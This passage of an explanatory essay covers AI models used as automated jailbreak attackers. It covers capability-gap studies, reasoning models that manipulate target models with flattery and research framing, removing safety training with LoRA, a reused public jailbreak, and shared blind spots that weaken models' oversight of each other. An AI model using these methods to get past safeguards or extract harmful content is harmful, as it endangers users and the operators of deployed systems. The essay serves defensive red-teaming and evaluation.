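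The other drawback is that similar models may share blind spots. Panfilov and his co-authors cite research, co-written by Geiping, which found that AI models increasingly make the same mistakes and that this weakens their oversight of each other. An attacker that overlooks the same things as its target will miss some of the target's weaknesses, and a similar judge may not notice. The risk is highest when one company builds the attacker, the target and the test, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Using attackers from several companies would help, as would using people, whose mistakes are less likely to match a model's.

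People also disagree about which automated attacks are worth studying. In the preprint known as "Claudini", a coding agent working for Panfilov and his colleagues invented attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones. These algorithms search mathematically for inputs that break a model, and those inputs can look like gibberish. This is impressive automated research, but it doesn't show that AI has become better than people at persuasion, which the capability-gap study was meant to measure.

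Critics argue that optimised attacks get more attention than realistic ones. Nasr and colleagues trace this focus to research on image recognition, where simple algorithms broke defences far better than any person could. Researchers then tried the same approach on language models, but it proved slow, expensive and often less effective than an expert's trial and error. Gleave was surprised that many of the most effective techniques in FAR.AI's tests were closer to "social engineering a rather credulous individual". Optimised attacks are still useful for finding the worst case, especially when an attacker has access to the model's internals. But a company that tests only against them could miss the attacks it is likely to face.

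The best results so far suggest dividing the work between people and machines. In FAR.AI's tests, a person chose the combinations and a program ran them, and Kritz and colleagues got better results from their model attackers by giving them human strategies. Models should probably do most of the attacking because they can make many more attempts. People should choose what to look for and check that the models are really trying. Some people should also keep attacking independently, since it is unclear how hard the human testers tried in the comparison most favourable to machines.

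## Does releasing a stronger open model put existing systems at risk?

Models that are good testers are also good attackers, and anyone can download those with open weights. Panfilov and his co-authors argue that each stronger open model therefore raises the risk to systems already in use. They are probably right about older systems that hold private data or can take actions. But someone who only wants dangerous information has little reason to attack an older system, because they can usually get that information directly from the new model.

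### How the risk would rise

A company may keep a product in service after another developer publishes the weights of a more capable model than the one the product uses. Someone could then download the newer model, strip out its safety training, and use it to attack the less capable model in the older product. To remove safety training, Panfilov and colleagues needed only about 1,500 harmful examples and LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

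The study's median curve gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a product's model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro and the best open model scores 70%, then under the likelier reading of the curve's formula, attacks using the open model would succeed on about 61% of harmful requests. A new open model that scores 86% would raise that to about 89%, even if the company changed nothing. A new release makes less difference to a product that almost any model could already break, or to one whose safety training is so heavy that attacks would still rarely work.

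Panfilov and his co-authors present their curve partly as a way to estimate how long an AI product will stay safe. They recommend retesting deployed systems rather than banning open models.

### Direct misuse and attacks on other systems

People can misuse an unlocked open model directly, for instance to write malicious software, or use it to break another AI system. Panfilov and his co-authors don't separate these two risks in their main text, but the distinction matters a lot when judging how much danger a release adds.

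Someone who wants instructions for making a poison would probably get a better answer from an unlocked open model than from a weaker deployed one, so using the open model to extract the same instructions from the weaker one would waste time. The deployed system is worth attacking only if it has something the open model lacks, such as customer records or the authority to issue refunds.

The study didn't test attacks of that kind. It counted an attack as successful if the target model answered a harmful request, but someone who has a stronger open model has little need to get such answers from an older one. It's unclear whether the same persuasion would get an assistant to hand over private data.

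A misuser has a good reason to attack a closed model that is more capable than any open one, because it may provide information that open models can't. Panfilov and his co-authors write that an attacking model "loses leverage" once the target becomes more capable, but their curve predicts frequent failure only when the gap is fairly large. On the more likely reading, an open model that scores 86% would succeed on more than half of requests until the target scored about 93%. A small lead in capability is therefore poor protection, and a closed model with such a lead depends mainly on its safeguards.

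### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine target models. Reasoning models work through a problem before they reply, so the attackers could plan in notes that the targets never saw. The researchers gave each attacker written instructions, without unlocking it, and had it hold a ten-turn conversation with each target about each of 70 harmful requests.

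The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, which is easy to misread as an average. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got the most harmful grade of answer from at least one target. With 36 pairings and ten replies in each, every request had 360 chances to succeed. The results for individual models vary much more:

| Model | Role | Share of requests with a top harm score |
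|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 71% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 3% |

Some of these results fit the capability-gap account. The researchers also tested an attacker that doesn't reason before replying, DeepSeek-V3. Only 4 of the 900 replies it drew (0.4%) got the top harm score. For the four reasoning models together, the share ranged from 2.3% on drugs to 7.9% on cybercrime. Among the targets, o4-mini resisted the attacks better than the less capable GPT-4o.

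But Qwen3 235B doesn't fit the pattern. Its July 2025 version scores 146 on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, while DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score between 140 and 142. The study may have used an earlier version, but Qwen3's failures don't look like a lack of knowledge. It kept telling targets what tactics it was using, and sometimes it lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

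Claude 4 Sonnet was the most resistant target, which is also hard to explain by capability. It gave a fully harmful answer to only 2 of the 70 requests, against 24 for o4-mini. Yet Epoch AI rates Claude Opus 4, the larger model in the same family, at 143, only a little below o4-mini at 147. Safety training is a more likely explanation for the difference.

Hagendorff and colleagues nevertheless reach a conclusion much like Panfilov's, warning of an "alignment regression" in which each generation of more capable models wears down the safeguards of earlier ones. Their results also show that an attacker doesn't always need open weights, since the closed models Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash readily carried out attacks. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) extended earlier findings about harmful retraining to closed models that customers could fine-tune, including GPT-4o. However, a company can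 later restrict access to a closed model, which it can't do once a model's weights are published.

Hagendorff and colleagues say that reasoning models make jailbreaking accessible to non-experts. This is true only if an expert has already written good instructions. When the researchers gave a model only a brief instruction to jailbreak the target, it didn't seem able to succeed. They have not published their full instructions.

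The study also tested a simple remedy for deployed systems, a fixed safety reminder attached to every message the target received. With the reminder, only 5 of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages produced a jailbreak, and the average peak harm score fell from 4.0 to 2.6 out of 5. An operator whose product fails a retest might therefore be able to improve it without replacing the model. But the researchers didn't measure whether the reminder made the targets less helpful, and an attacker that had practised against it might do better.

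### Evidence of direct misuse

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request made without a jailbreak, but three attacks that need little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area, from biological weapons to cyberattacks. The quickest took about 15 minutes and reused, unchanged, a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. The slowest took two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

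The team used DeepSeek's own online service, so they didn't have to retrain the model or even download it. DeepSeek could try to block the public jailbreak on its own servers, but it can't fix the copies that other people run. The test is strong evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is easy to misuse directly, but it didn't measure how well the model attacks other AI systems.

Criminals are already using open models, though mostly against ordinary computer systems. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports a 24 November statement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency says AI has made attacks faster and cheaper, largely because attackers can combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models, so open weights are only part of the problem.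 The statement is about cyberattacks, not jailbreaks, so it is relevant to direct misuse.

Still, the pattern resembles the one Panfilov expects. The NCSC says attackers aren't exploiting new kinds of weakness. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate and exploit them at scale. Those organisations became less safe without changing anything, because the attackers got better tools.

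### How long does a closed model stay ahead?

Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from about four to eight months. Epoch AI put the average overall gap at four months in May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a longer gap for cyber skills, six to seven months as of October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in its earlier evaluations.

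CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind overall. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was roughly level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

If these gaps persist and a closed model that is among the best at launch stays in service for a year, open models will be at least as capable as it is for the last four to eight months of that year. Products built on smaller, cheaper models may be less capable than the best open models from the day they launch. However, these estimates don't measure skill at attacking other models, where the gap could be longer or shorter.

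### Defenders need open models too

Panfilov's study depended on open models because the researchers needed attackers whose refusals they could remove. A bank that follows his advice and retests its customer assistant also needs a strong attacker that won't refuse, and one it can run without sending confidential data to another company. It can use a newly released open model for this, and so measure the risk that the release creates.

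Open models can also help defenders during an actual attack. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

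The critic's point applies to jailbreaks too. An attacker can start using a new open model the day it comes out, while a company may need weeks to retest its product and fix what it finds. Developers could shorten that head start by giving the operators of important systems early access to the model. This would keep most of the benefits of openness, though it wouldn't help the many small operators who never retest.

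### Testing attack skill before release

Panfilov and his co-authors propose testing a model's attack skill before release. This test matters most for open models, because the developer can't later restrict who uses them. Developers may face little outside pressure to run it, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models hasn't covered open ones so far, according to The Next Web.

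Panfilov and his co-authors advise testing persuasion too, because they found a link between attackers' success and their scores in social sciences, which they take to include psychology, health and philosophy. They speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight, as human con artists do. They add that developers have few standard tests for persuasion.

The pattern is suggestive but not strong evidence. More capable models do better at almost everything, so all the correlations are high, and the finding rests on differences between those correlations across just 22 attackers, many from the same model families. Panfilov and his co-authors acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link and that multiple-choice questions don't measure persuasion directly.

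In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, the attacking models used flattery or tried to build rapport in about 85% of cases, and presented requests as educational or as research in about 69%. But these tactics largely matched the ones suggested in the models' instructions. The study therefore shows that models can apply persuasive techniques when told to, but it doesn't establish that more persuasive models succeed more often.

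It would be better to measure attack skill directly, by having the model attack other systems. Qwen3 235B would have seemed a dangerous attacker if judged by an exam, but it was a poor one in practice. For an open model, the developer should test an unlocked copy, since attackers will make one anyway, and have both it and the best existing open model attack the same set of older products. Some of those products should control tools or hold dummy private data, because a stronger open model adds the most danger there. OpenAI has shown that this kind of test is feasible by comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-Red in data-theft scenarios.

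The developer would also have to try hard to get good attacks out of the model. In Hagendorff's study, a model that seemed harmless when given a brief order became an effective attacker when given detailed instructions. A developer that tried only the brief order could publish a reassuring result that outsiders with better instructions might disprove within days.
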